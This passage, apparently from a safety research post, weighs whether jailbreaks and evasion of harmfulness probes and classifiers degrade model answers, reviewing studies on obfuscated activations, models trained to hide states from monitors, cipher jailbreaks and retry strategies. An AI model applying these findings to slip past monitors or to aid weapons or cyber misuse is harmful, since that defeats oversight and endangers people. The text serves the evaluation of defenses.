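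The toy model is highly simplified. Output quality may not fall in proportion to t. A 10% drop in t might ruin a long derivation, while a model might still recall a well-known fact after t is halved. A real model may also encode the same information along several directions, including some that the detector ignores, in which case limiting t would not limit the skill. BERT recovers deleted word-class information in later layers, which suggests that this kind of redundancy exists.

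### Whether harmfulness is separate from skill

The evidence so far on how much of a harmfulness detector's score comes from skill is indirect. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied three open chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They recorded activations at the last word of the user's request and at the end of the input, after the formatting that closes the user's turn. At the last word, activations for harmful requests grouped together whether or not the model refused them. At the end of the input, activations grouped by whether the model refused, even for harmless requests that it refused by mistake.

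Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the models use the harmfulness and refusal signals. They took harmless requests, added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and shifted the activations. Shifting them in the harmfulness direction tended to make the model answer yes, while shifting them in the refusal direction tended to leave the answer at no. They also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely in place.

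*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found a similar but incomplete separation in attacks spread over several turns. So overcoming refusal and evading a detector can involve different internal changes, each of which may or may not degrade the output. A jailbreak that only weakens refusal would still leave a signal that a harmfulness probe could detect.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, has evidence on both sides. In some less widely used languages, a probe could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones even when the models failed to refuse the harmful ones. In the languages with the least training data, the probe's accuracy fell towards chance, which is consistent with the models failing to understand the text. In those languages the intuition behind the damage argument seems right, because a model that can't understand a request can hardly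 answer it well. But the signal can also disappear in other ways, and an attacker has every reason to look for one that leaves the model's understanding intact.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than the evidence above to separating harmfulness from the chemistry or programming that a harmful answer needs. The researchers scored every weight in a model by how much it contributes to harmful answers, excluded the weights that matter for ordinary tasks, and set the highest-scoring of the rest to zero. In models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, removing about one weight in 100,000 to 200,000 sharply reduced harmful answers under several jailbreaks. Scores on mathematics, code and general knowledge stayed largely intact, though the models became worse at following instructions and refused more often. When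 the researchers also disabled refusal, the altered models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text.

The results of Orgad and colleagues support the damage argument in one way and weaken it in another. They suggest that harmful answers depend on some machinery of their own, which can break while the rest of the model works normally. If evading a detector disturbed that machinery, the harmful answer would get worse, but the damage wouldn't show up on a standard benchmark. However, Orgad and colleagues also found that the altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were harmful. The weights for recognising harm and the weights for producing it were largely different. A detector that picks up the model's recognition of harm might therefore be evaded without affecting the model's ability to produce it.

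I find the second reading a bit more plausible for a probe on the user's prompt, since such a probe is most likely to pick up recognition. But the study altered weights, and an attacker who sends text changes only activations, so neither reading has been tested directly. The same method also failed to separate factual knowledge from a model's other abilities. Evading a detector that responds to knowledge of chemistry would therefore probably degrade an attacker's output, but such a detector would also flag chemists.

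The separation was clear mainly in models with safety training, and it grew with model size. Akbari and colleagues found the same tendency with gender and profession, on a different kind of task. Both results suggest that hiding harmfulness will damage the task less as models improve, though nobody has measured this for detector evasion.

### The direct evidence

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, found that evading detectors of database-query writing made a small open model's queries correct less often, and that accuracy fell further when the detectors covered more layers. *Neural Chameleons* (2025) reports that specially trained models evaded detectors with only a modest loss on standard benchmarks.

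The database result shows that the first two premises can both hold in a working language model, since the model did worse at its task when it had to hide what the detector was watching for. The effect of extra layers also makes sense, because each watched layer leaves fewer places to keep the information the task requires.

But the detectors detected the same skill that the experiment measured. In the toy model, this is a detector whose score depends only on t and not on u, so we would expect evading it to reduce task performance. A company that deployed such a detector would flag every programmer who asked for help with a database. A detector of harmful use is supposed to distinguish a chemist's question from a poisoner's when both need the same chemistry. The more separable harmfulness is from the chemistry, the less the database result applies to detectors of harmful use.

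The result also comes from one harmless task and one small model. Performance might drop more on a harder task, which has more steps to disturb, and less in a larger model. The researchers measured the loss only under the methods they tried, so it may not be the lowest possible. In amnesic probing, a more careful method shrank a loss of over 80 points to 15 or less.

*Neural Chameleons* is a counterexample to the claim that hiding a signal must damage a model in general. It is much weaker evidence about misuse, because those models had to be trained to hide their states, which a customer who can only send prompts to a company's model cannot do. A modest loss on standard benchmarks also does not rule out a larger loss on the particular answer the model produces while evading the detector.

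Evading a detector doesn't have to damage the answer, but it probably does when the detector relies on the skill the answer needs. Researchers have not yet published a comparison that would show where today's harmfulness probes fall between these two cases.

### What a decisive comparison needs

The comparison has to separate the effect of refusal from the effect of the detector. Testers can do this by running the same questions under four conditions:

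| | No detector | Detector to get past |
|---|---|---|
| **Model doesn't refuse** | Baseline | Evasion alone |
| **Model refuses** | Jailbreak alone | Jailbreak and evasion |

Suppose accuracy is 80% at baseline, 72% with a jailbreak alone, and 60% with both a jailbreak and detector evasion. Explaining the last 12-point drop requires a fourth condition, evasion alone. If accuracy in that condition is 68%, evasion lowers accuracy by 12 points whether or not the prompt must also overcome refusal. If it is 80%, evasion alone does not lower accuracy, and the drop comes from having to overcome refusal and evade the detector in the same prompt. An attacker might avoid this second kind of loss with a better prompt.

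For the tasks, testers can use harmless questions with known answers and a model trained to refuse them, as Nikolić and colleagues did. The choice of detector matters even more. The forbidden questions, which stand in for harmful ones, should require the same skill as a set of permitted questions but differ in some other way. For example, testers could forbid questions about one family of harmless compounds and permit equally hard questions about another, then train the detector to tell the two apart. They should also run a second detector that detects chemistry in general. If answers get worse only when the model evades the second detector, the loss comes from that detector's targeting the skill itself. Testers should report each loss alongside the share of permitted questions that the detector flags, which would show whether it would be practical to deploy.

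A control like the random deletions in amnesic probing would help too. Testers could train a third detector on the same questions with the labels shuffled, so that it detects nothing meaningful, and put the same effort into evading it. Any loss in task performance under this detector would come from changing the model's activations to evade an arbitrary detector. Only a loss beyond that would come from hiding the forbidden topic.

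The test needs models of several sizes, preferably from one family, because the erasure and pruning results both suggest that hiding the signal damages the task less in more capable models. If the loss in task performance fell from 20% in a small model to 5% in a large one, it would be a poor reason to trust the detector on the next, more capable model.

It also needs enough questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 60% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs

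n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. Smaller effects take many more answered questions to detect, about 1,530 for a fall from 60% to 55%. If only 60% of attempts produce an answer, testers need to start with about 640 questions to get 385 answers.

The formula assumes different questions in each condition. Using the same questions in both removes the noise from some being harder than others, which can considerably reduce the number needed. If evasion turns 15% of the answers from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, accuracy still falls by 10 points, but around 150 questions are enough to detect it. Testers won't know these percentages in advance, so planning for 385 is safer.

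Testing each evasion method on more questions gives a more precise estimate of how it affects answer quality, but it doesn't help testers find more methods. Suppose testers try 100 methods, chosen at random from all those available, and every one lowers the quality of the answers. Methods that don't lower quality could still make up 3% of the total, and in practice testers try the methods they already know rather than a random sample.

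## How much quality jailbroken models lose in the larger studies

The third premise of the damage argument is that every available way to evade a detector makes the answer worse. The best measurements of lost quality concern refusal training and text classifiers more than activation-based detectors, so they can't settle the premise for probes. But they cover far more jailbreaks and questions than the database experiment, and they show whether people can evade other safeguards without losing answer quality.

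### Making harmless questions forbidden

Nikolić and colleagues used three methods to make models refuse harmless questions about biology and mathematics. The simplest was to use the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, to tell the model not to answer questions on the subject. They also trained some models further on such questions followed by refusals.

The Claude 3.5 Haiku test relied on the refusal training the model already had. A language model rewrote school mathematics problems to be about topics such as bombs and drug trafficking, but kept the numbers and the logic. For example, a problem about adding apples might become one about adding bombs, which a cautious model may refuse to solve. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the rewritten problems. The system prompt made Llama 3.1 70B refuse 99.6% of ordinary mathematics questions, but the smallest Llama model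 refused only 69.5%.

A model might get a bomb problem wrong because of its strange wording rather than the jailbreak. To control for this, the team also rewrote the problems to be about unicorns, potions and rare gems, which are just as odd in a mathematics problem but harmless. They kept a bomb problem only if the model could solve its unicorn version, and they used accuracy on the unicorn problems as the baseline. Llama 3.1 405B solves 95.1% of the original school problems but only 52.0% of the unicorn versions, so without this control the team would have attributed the drop caused by the rewriting to jailbreaks.

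Training Llama 3.1 8B to refuse mathematics did not seem to damage its general ability. It answered 83.6% of questions in the humanities and social sciences correctly before the training and 84.6% after, a difference too small to matter.

The team used five sets of questions: 1,000 multiple-choice biosecurity questions, 1,000 school mathematics problems, and competition mathematics problems at three levels of difficulty. They tried eight jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on the rewritten school problems.

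### From no loss to almost total loss

The jailbreak tax ranged from about zero to 92%. An attack that only reversed the system prompt's instruction restored Llama 3.1 70B's full accuracy in both biology and mathematics, so overcoming a refusal doesn't have to make the answer worse, at least when the refusal comes from an instruction. Two other attacks also kept most of the model's accuracy. The largest losses came from attacks in which a second language model rewrote the request. One of these removed 91% of Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school problems.

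Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell by up to 26% on the rewritten problems. Some attacks got it to answer over 99% of the time, so nearly every attempt looked successful even though many of the answers were wrong. In one example, a model had to work out how much more one worker earned than another after 20 shipments. It correctly answered 20 kilograms on the unicorn version. When jailbroken, it reasoned at length on the forbidden version, split the shipments across pay rates for no good reason and answered 7.

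Nikolić and colleagues found little pattern in the losses. Attacks that got answers equally often could reduce accuracy by very different amounts. Losses were about as high in the 405-billion-parameter model as in the smaller ones. Harder mathematics didn't reliably increase the losses either. On the hardest competition problems, one attack reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by more than 80% and two others reduced it by more than 40%, but the two attacks that rewrote requests most heavily caused even larger losses on the school problems.

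The low losses should be interpreted cautiously. One of the attacks that preserved accuracy got answers to fewer than a fifth of the biology questions, and its accuracy loss may be low only because those questions were the easy ones. The attack that overrode the system prompt is also a poor model of a real attack, since a company's customers usually can't edit its system prompt.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues later ran a smaller test on a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4. They measured its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, under two attacks of a kind that had got past Anthropic's earlier text classifiers. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other, relative losses of 56% and 34%. The lower score isn't far above the 25% expected from guessing. The test shows that a strong model can still lose more than half its accuracy,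 but two attacks are too few to show how much the best attack would reduce it.

### Twenty-eight jailbreaks on Claude models

Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic published a much broader test in May 2026. They collected 28 jailbreaks, most from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards, either for Anthropic's bounty programme or at the British and American government institutes that test AI models. Nineteen disguise text with some form of cipher, and the other nine use methods such as role-play. The team tested each jailbreak on five Claude models, using five multiple-choice tests, mostly in biology. They ran the strongest model, Opus 4.6, both at its ordinary setting and at maximum thinking effort, which lets it reason longest before answering.

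The average loss fell steadily as the models became more capable:

| Model | Average loss over 28 jailbreaks and five tests |
|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking effort | 7.7% |

Zhu and colleagues report the first and last figures, and the others can be calculated from the accuracies they publish. The results for each test show where the losses come from. Each cell lists accuracy without a jailbreak, average accuracy with one, and the loss.

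| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking effort |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP Bio, knowledge relevant to biosecurity | 82.2% → 55.1% (33%) | 89.9% → 87.8% (2%) |
| ProtocolQA, questions about laboratory protocols | 53.7% → 37.5% (30%) | 66.7% → 66.7% (0%) |
| VCT, virology, text questions only | 47.9% → 32.7% (32%) | 71.9% → 67.4% (6%) |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 64.6% → 39.1% (39%) | 92.4% → 87.3% (6%) |
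| CloningScenarios, multi-step DNA cloning problems | 57.6% → 39.7% (31%) | 97.0% → 73.2% (25%) |

Nearly two thirds of the 7.7% average loss for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort comes from CloningScenarios. Without it, the average would be 3.5%. The CloningScenarios result is the least reliable of the five. All the baseline scores on it are multiples of 1/33, which fits a test of only 33 questions. If Opus 4.6 had answered two fewer questions correctly without a jailbreak, its loss would have been 19% instead of 25%.

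This test also shows how a percentage loss can mislead. More thinking raised Opus 4.6's jailbroken accuracy from 62.7% to 73.2%, so an attacker would have got better answers. But accuracy without a jailbreak rose more, from 75.8% to 97.0%, so the loss grew from 17% to 25%. On all five tests, jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum effort beat Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak.

The team kept the best score from its ten ways of prompting, both for the baseline and for each jailbreak. No single way was best in more than about a fifth of the 840 combinations of model, test and jailbreak, so a study that used just one would have made jailbreaks look more damaging to quality than they need to be. The method slightly overstates what attackers can achieve, because they have no answer key for checking which way worked best, though they could practise on harmless questions first. It also understates what they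 can achieve in one respect, because the jailbreaks were fixed templates and a determined attacker would adjust the template as well as the question.

### Why stronger models lose less

A model has to decode a disguised question before it can answer it. Zhu and colleagues reviewed GPQA Diamond transcripts from three of the models and found a correlation of 0.79 between decoding the text and answering correctly. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. By contrast, the losses from jailbreaks without ciphers dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and mostly stayed below 10% from then on.

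The 33.1% average loss for Haiku 4.5 depends heavily on the mix of attacks. Two thirds of the collection used ciphers, and a collection with fewer of them would have given a lower average. For premise 3, the attacks that reduce quality least matter more than the average, and at least one published attack caused almost no loss on any of the models, including Haiku 4.5. That doesn't refute the premise by itself, because Anthropic's current classifiers block most of the 28 jailbreaks, and a blocked attack doesn't show that evasion preserves quality.

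The study also did not test the effect of overcoming a refusal, which a real attacker would have to do. Its questions were harmless, and the models would have answered them without a jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues therefore measured how much the jailbreaks' wording and encoding interfere with answering, as Souly and colleagues had done on GPT-4o. If a jailbreak made a model refuse a harmless question, the refusal counted as a wrong answer, which would increase the measured loss. But a model might also withhold something on a dangerous question after agreeing to answer it, and these tests would not detect that.

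### Reasoning, recall and longer prompts

Losses were generally larger on tests that need reasoning. Jailbroken models' scores fell by an average of 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio, which mainly tests recall. Zhu and colleagues measured how much reasoning each test needs by comparing each model's accuracy when it answered immediately with its best accuracy when it reasoned first. The average gain from reasoning was about 1 point on WMDP Bio, 7 on ProtocolQA and VCT, 17 on CloningScenarios and 25 on GPQA Diamond.

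They then ranked the five tests by this gain and by the loss from jailbreaks. The rank correlation between the two was 0.90 (1 is a perfect match) for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at its ordinary setting, 0.60 for Sonnet 4, and 0.30 for Haiku 4.5, which lost about a third of its accuracy on every test.

With only five tests, a correlation of 0.90 or more would occur by chance about 4% of the time, because 5 of the 120 possible orderings match a given ranking at least that well. Finding it in three models is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because all three faced the same tests and jailbreaks. At maximum thinking effort, the published accuracies for Opus 4.6 give a correlation of only 0.60. Zhu and colleagues rightly call the pattern suggestive.

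The extra loss on the reasoning tests may come partly from the amount of disguised text the model has to read. In the same data, jailbreaks that add more text to the prompt cause larger losses, with a rank correlation of 0.69 between added length and loss. The same jailbreak also adds far more text to a long question than to a short one. The median jailbreak adds about 1,300 tokens to a question from ProtocolQA or WMDP Bio, 2,100 to one from VCT, 2,200 to one from GPQA Diamond and nearly 16,000 to one from CloningScenarios. Ranking the tests by added length predicts the losses of Opus 4.6 just as well as ranking them by reasoning, and predicts them better at maximum thinking effort (0.90 against 0.60).

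The team suggests, but didn't test, that the two explanations are connected. Reading a complicated jailbreak may use up some of the capacity a model needs for a long chain of reasoning, and a small early mistake may then spoil the rest of the chain. This differs from the damage argument because the loss would come from the extra work the jailbreak gives the model, not from hiding something from a detector. An attack that added hardly any work would avoid the loss.

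Jailbreaks may reduce quality most on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, the team gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to an agent built on a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. The agent could work through many steps, use tools and hand parts of the work to copies of itself. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak and an average of about 35% with nine jailbreaks, a relative loss of 40%. The same model's average losses on the multiple-choice tests were 8–15%.

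The 40% is a rough figure. The loss was only 1.7% with one jailbreak but 75.6% with the worst, and each was tested on 30 tasks, so the margins of error are wide. With the cipher jailbreaks, the agent was supposed to disguise all its work so that a monitor wouldn't notice it, but it did so in only 28% to 77% of its turns, depending on the cipher. A real attacker who had to keep everything disguised might lose more than 40%. But the team had adapted jailbreaks written for single questions, and someone who designed one for agents might lose less. Nobody yet knows which effect is bigger. The result still matters because a person attempting something difficult may want a model to carry out a whole project rather than answer individual questions.

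### Whether the classifier read activations

Zhu and colleagues found that one attack got past Anthropic's deployed classifier on 92–100% of 25 harmful biology prompts, depending on the model. Quality fell by less than 5%, and it fell no further where the classifier's score was lower.

This is the closest thing to a direct test of premise 3 on a deployed safeguard, so it matters a great deal whether the classifier used activations, but the paper does not specify. It calls the safeguard an "exchange classifier", a name Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use mostly for a language model that reads the prompt and the answer together, but sometimes for probes. Anthropic had also built its system combining a probe with a text classifier by then. However, Zhu and colleagues describe using one classifier to score answers from three different models. A probe fitted to one model's activations would not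 work on another's, so this was probably a text classifier, or only the text-reading part of the combined system.

If so, the result is a strong counterexample to premise 3 for text classifiers but leaves the premise open for probes. Any loss from evading this classifier is only part of the total loss, so with a total under 5%, it must also have been under 5%. There was little reason to expect a loss from fooling a text classifier, because it doesn't use the answering model's activations. There is more reason to expect one with a probe, which does use them.

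The evidence on text classifiers also has gaps. The team measured evasion on the 25 harmful prompts but measured quality loss only on the harmless tests, so they never graded the answers that got past the classifier. An attempt counted as evasion if the classifier didn't block it, so a refusal or a useless answer could also count. And 25 prompts give only a rough estimate of the evasion rate, since even 25 successes out of 25 are compatible with a true rate of about 89%.

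Other jailbreaks that often got past the classifier reduced answer quality more, by around 10% to about a third. An unskilled attacker who picked one of those would get noticeably worse answers. This helps defenders only until the attacker gets access to the jailbreak that reduces quality less.

### Why the studies disagree about size and difficulty

Nikolić and colleagues found that larger jailbroken models lost about as much quality as smaller ones, and that harder questions didn't lead to larger losses. Zhu and colleagues found that better models lost less, and that losses were larger on tests that need more reasoning. Both findings can be right, because the studies differ in nearly everything that could affect the size of the loss.

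The two studies' models hardly overlap in ability, judging by their scores on biosecurity questions from the same collection. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in the earlier study, got 82.8% right, and Haiku 4.5, the weakest in the later one, got 82.2%. Haiku 4.5 also resembled the Llama models in having heavy losses that depended little on the kind of test. Perhaps jailbreaks stop impairing a model once it passes a certain level of ability, and none of the Llama models had reached that level. That would explain both of the earlier study's negative results.

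The difference between the attacks matters just as much. A cipher keeps all the information in a question, so a capable enough model can recover it. A second language model that rewrites a request may drop or change a detail, and then even a perfect target model will answer the wrong question. To prevent this, Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model to leave the question unchanged in some of their attacks, but losses from rewriting remained high. All 28 jailbreaks in the later study were fixed templates applied without a language model, so a stronger target should reduce losses more with these than with rewriting.

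Prompting effort probably widened the gap between models in the later study. Haiku 4.5 most often did best when the team asked directly for an answer, while the strongest models benefited from more elaborate instructions. Keeping the best of ten scores therefore captures more of what capable models can do. The earlier study didn't search for the best prompt in this way, so it may have underestimated some of its larger models.

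The two studies also use different denominators, with the later one counting all questions and the earlier one only answered questions. Suppose a weak model gives no usable answer to 30 questions in 100 and a strong one gives none to 5, but both are equally accurate on the rest. The later study would show a much bigger loss for the weak model, and the earlier one would show the same loss for both. Some of the trend across the Claude models may come from differences in how often they give a usable answer.

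Nikolić and colleagues compared easy mathematics with hard mathematics, both of which need several steps of reasoning, while Zhu and colleagues compared tests that need reasoning with tests that mostly need recall. Llama 3.1 70B solves 93.9% of school mathematics problems, but one slip in the working still ruins the answer. The very large losses on these problems are therefore compatible with the later finding that reasoning suffers more than recall.

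Of these explanations, the difference in attacks seems the most important. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had the same baseline score on GPQA Diamond, 74.2%. But Opus 4 lost 56% and 34% under the two attacks that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tried, while Sonnet 4.5 lost an average of 24% under the 28 attacks in the later study.

### From multiple choice to dangerous questions

Zhu and colleagues explicitly assume that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones, but the losses on harmful questions could be larger or smaller. Refusal training may still affect how a model writes about weapons after a jailbreak has overcome the refusal, which would make the losses larger. Orgad and colleagues' finding that harmful answers depend partly on separate weights also suggests larger losses. But an attacker working on one dangerous question can ask it in many forms and compare the answers,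 which could make the losses smaller in a way that no benchmark score accounts for.

The later study's multiple-choice format probably understates the losses. Five of the ten ways of asking put the answer options in a second message, in plain text, so a model that had decoded only part of a question could use them to guess the rest. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon has no options to supply, and would risk alerting a classifier by sending any undisguised. The agent test has no answer options, which may be one reason its losses were so much larger.

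Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models, all from one company, which has since released Claude Opus 5. They expect the general trend to hold for other model families, but nobody appears to have repeated the study on another company's leading models yet. The closest later check is *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), which reports that one kind of attack on two small Llama models caused no broad loss on six multiple-choice tests, with one exception.

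## How much harm a weakened answer can still enable

Premise 4 of the damage argument is that a weakened answer falls below what the person needs or could get elsewhere. This depends partly on the task, because the same 20% loss of quality can ruin one task and barely affect another.

### Gradual and all-or-nothing harm

Some harm grows gradually with the quality of a model's outputs. A text-message scammer, for example, benefits from every convincing message the model writes. If evading a detector makes a third of the messages useless, the scammer either earns roughly a third less or sends 50% more messages and earns the same. For tasks like this, evasion reduces harm by at most about the same percentage as it reduces quality.

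Other tasks fail unless every step is right. A chemical synthesis with a wrong third step may yield nothing, however good the other nine steps are. If the answer gets each of ten steps right with the same probability, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is that probability multiplied by itself ten times:

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

So a loss of about 8% per step removes 57% of the successes. The loss is greater on longer tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A model that got each step right 98% of the time would complete the attack in 52% of attempts. At 90% per step, it would succeed in 3%.

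This is the best case for premise 4, but it depends on how the errors are distributed. If ten answers have ten steps each and ten of the 100 steps are wrong, each answer might contain one error, and all ten fail. Or one answer might contain all ten errors, and the other nine succeed. The average score is 90% in both cases, so to estimate harm, testers also need to report how many answers were entirely correct.

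Many benchmark questions take several steps to solve, so a loss measured on a benchmark already includes some compounding across steps. Treating it as the loss at each step of a project would exaggerate the protection.

### Retries and repeated errors

A person who fails can try again. Suppose they can tell when an attempt has worked, and each new answer has an independent 34.9% chance of being right throughout. The chance that at least one of three attempts works is

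1 − (1 − 0.349)³ ≈ 0.72

Ten attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to 99%. An undamaged answer reaches 99% in three attempts, so the damage adds only seven. Checking each step is more efficient than repeating the whole procedure. Someone who can see at once whether a step has worked, and can redo it once, gets each step right 99% of the time and all ten right 90% of the time.

Lower answer quality is a weaker protection against cyberattacks than against biological weapons. A program runs or crashes within seconds, so an attacker can quickly check it and try again. A biological procedure may take days to fail, and the failure may not reveal which step was wrong.

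If the model makes the same errors on every attempt, retrying doesn't help, and the person's chance of success stays at 35%. Real errors are probably a mixture of repeated and random ones. If each kind accounts for half of the 10% error rate, three attempts give a 56% chance of success, and no number of attempts can raise it above 60%.

So it matters whether evasion causes errors that vary from answer to answer or the same error every time. A prompt that confuses the model may produce different mistakes each time, while a prompt that leaves out a detail of the question will produce the same gap in every answer. Testers could ask each question many times and check whether the wrong answers agree.

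AISI's results suggest that models get stuck, even when nobody is weakening their answers. On the 32-step attack, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, although each run could use up to 100 million tokens. That looks more like a repeated failure than bad luck. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or couldn't sustain a long plan.

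### How expertise changes the result

So far we have assumed that the person follows the answer exactly as written. An expert would notice and fix some of the mistakes, but an expert also needs less help. The table covers a ten-step task for three people, assuming that each step is right 90% of the time in the weakened answer and 98% of the time in the undamaged one. The numbers in the second and third columns are invented, and the rest are calculated from them and these rates.

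| Person | Steps they get right alone | Errors in the answer they fix | Success alone | Success with weakened answer | Success with undamaged answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 60% | None | 1% | 35% | 82% |
| Student | 85% | Half | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| Expert | 95% | Four in five | 60% | 82% | 96% |

Weakening the answer lowers the novice's chance of success by 47 points and the expert's by only 14. The weakened answer helps the student most, raising their chance by 40 points. The student can fix half of the mistakes but doesn't know enough to manage alone. A safety team that considers only complete novices and experts would miss this group.

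Skill at getting past safeguards is also different from skill in biology or chemistry. Someone very good at evading detectors might not recognise a wrong reagent, so the loss of quality in the answer would protect people well against them. It would protect people much less if that person passed the method on to a trained chemist.

### When a wrong answer causes an accident

One objection to counting lower answer quality as protection is that a confident wrong answer may itself hurt someone. A person following faulty instructions might release a toxic gas in a block of flats, or write a program that spreads much further than they intended.

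Whether the added risk of an accident outweighs the lower chance of success depends on how bad the intended harm was compared with an accident. Suppose weakening the answer lowers the chance of success from 82% to 35% and raises the chance of an accident from 5% to 20%. Expected harm then rises only if an accident does more than about three times as much harm as a success, because the chance of success fell by 47 points while the chance of an accident rose by 15.

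An accident in the maker's kitchen is very unlikely to be three times worse than an attack meant to kill thousands, but an explosion at home could easily be three times worse than damage to a neighbour's car. The accident rates here are made up, and real ones would be hard to get. Still, the objection gives developers a reason to prefer blocking an answer to weakening it, since someone who gets no instructions can't have an accident by following them.

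### Novices in a real laboratory

The calculations also assume that a person can carry out a correct instruction. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much good text helps beginners do practical work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience took part in 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

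The participants worked alone with a harmless virus on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could attempt each task as often as time allowed. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). Because only nine people succeeded, the ratio of the two rates, 0.79, is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Even if the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

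Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, but no benefit is quite possible, and a tenfold benefit on a typical task is very unlikely.

People with language models also got further before failing. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. They fell behind only at completing the DNA assembly task, for which the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong reagents. They first requested materials sooner than the other participants, but their requests were correct about as often. These novices failed to see flaws in plausible advice,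 and nobody had deliberately weakened the answers they were given.

The study also shows that novices can still fail with unlimited attempts. Participants could repeat failed tasks for up to eight weeks, but around 94% still didn't complete the core sequence, perhaps because they repeated their mistakes or because each attempt took too long.

These results contrast sharply with those of written tests, in which models outperform PhD-level experts at writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected success rates of 27% with language models and 12% without. To explain the gap, Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write the benchmark questions and know how to use the answers, while novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Some skills may also be easier to learn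 by watching, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The trial suggests a rough upper limit on how much weakened answers could help novices. If undamaged answers from mid-2025 models gave novices only a modest advantage, weakened answers from the same models would probably have given them less, and a detector that weakened answers would have had little advantage to remove. The trial did not test weakened answers, so it can't show how much protection weakening them provides.

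Measuring that effect directly would take a very large trial. In the researchers' model, the benefit for the core sequence is 1.32-fold, which would raise a success rate from 6.6% to 8.7%. If damage removed a third of that gain, the rate would be 8.0%. Detecting the difference between 8.7% and 8.0% with the usual 80% power would take about 24,000 people in each group.

The ceiling may already be out of date. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because newer biology tools make fewer errors and people are getting better at using them. But the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

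### What an unguarded model could provide

The most important alternative to a weakened answer is an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. An attacker can run it privately, where no company monitors its use, and AISI notes that refusal training is often easy to reverse with access to the parameters. So the attacker is choosing between a weakened answer from a stronger model and an intact answer from a weaker one.

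Let C be the quality of the closed model's undamaged answer, O the quality of the open model's answer, and L the total loss (jailbreak tax plus evasion cost). The weakened answer is better only if C × (1 − L) is greater than O, which means

L < 1 − O/C

Test scores from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) allow a rough estimate of this limit. The scores in the table come from its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which compares that open-weight model with several closed ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The last column is calculated from those scores.

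| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | GPT-5.5 (closed) | Loss that would make them equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, turning software flaws into working attacks | 21.4% | 40.7% | 47% |
| CTF-Archive, hacking challenges | 39.3% | 70.5% | 44% |
| FrontierScience, olympiad science problems | 74.5% | 79.0% | 6% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 91.4% | 95.5% | 4% |

GPT-5.5 could lose more than 40% of its quality on the cyber tests and still match the open model, but a loss of around 5% on the science tests would eliminate its lead. On these tests, Premise 4 is therefore much easier to satisfy for scientific knowledge than for cyberattacks. However, the science gaps are within the margin of error, and scores on GPQA Diamond are so close to the maximum that the test may not reveal differences that matter on harder problems.

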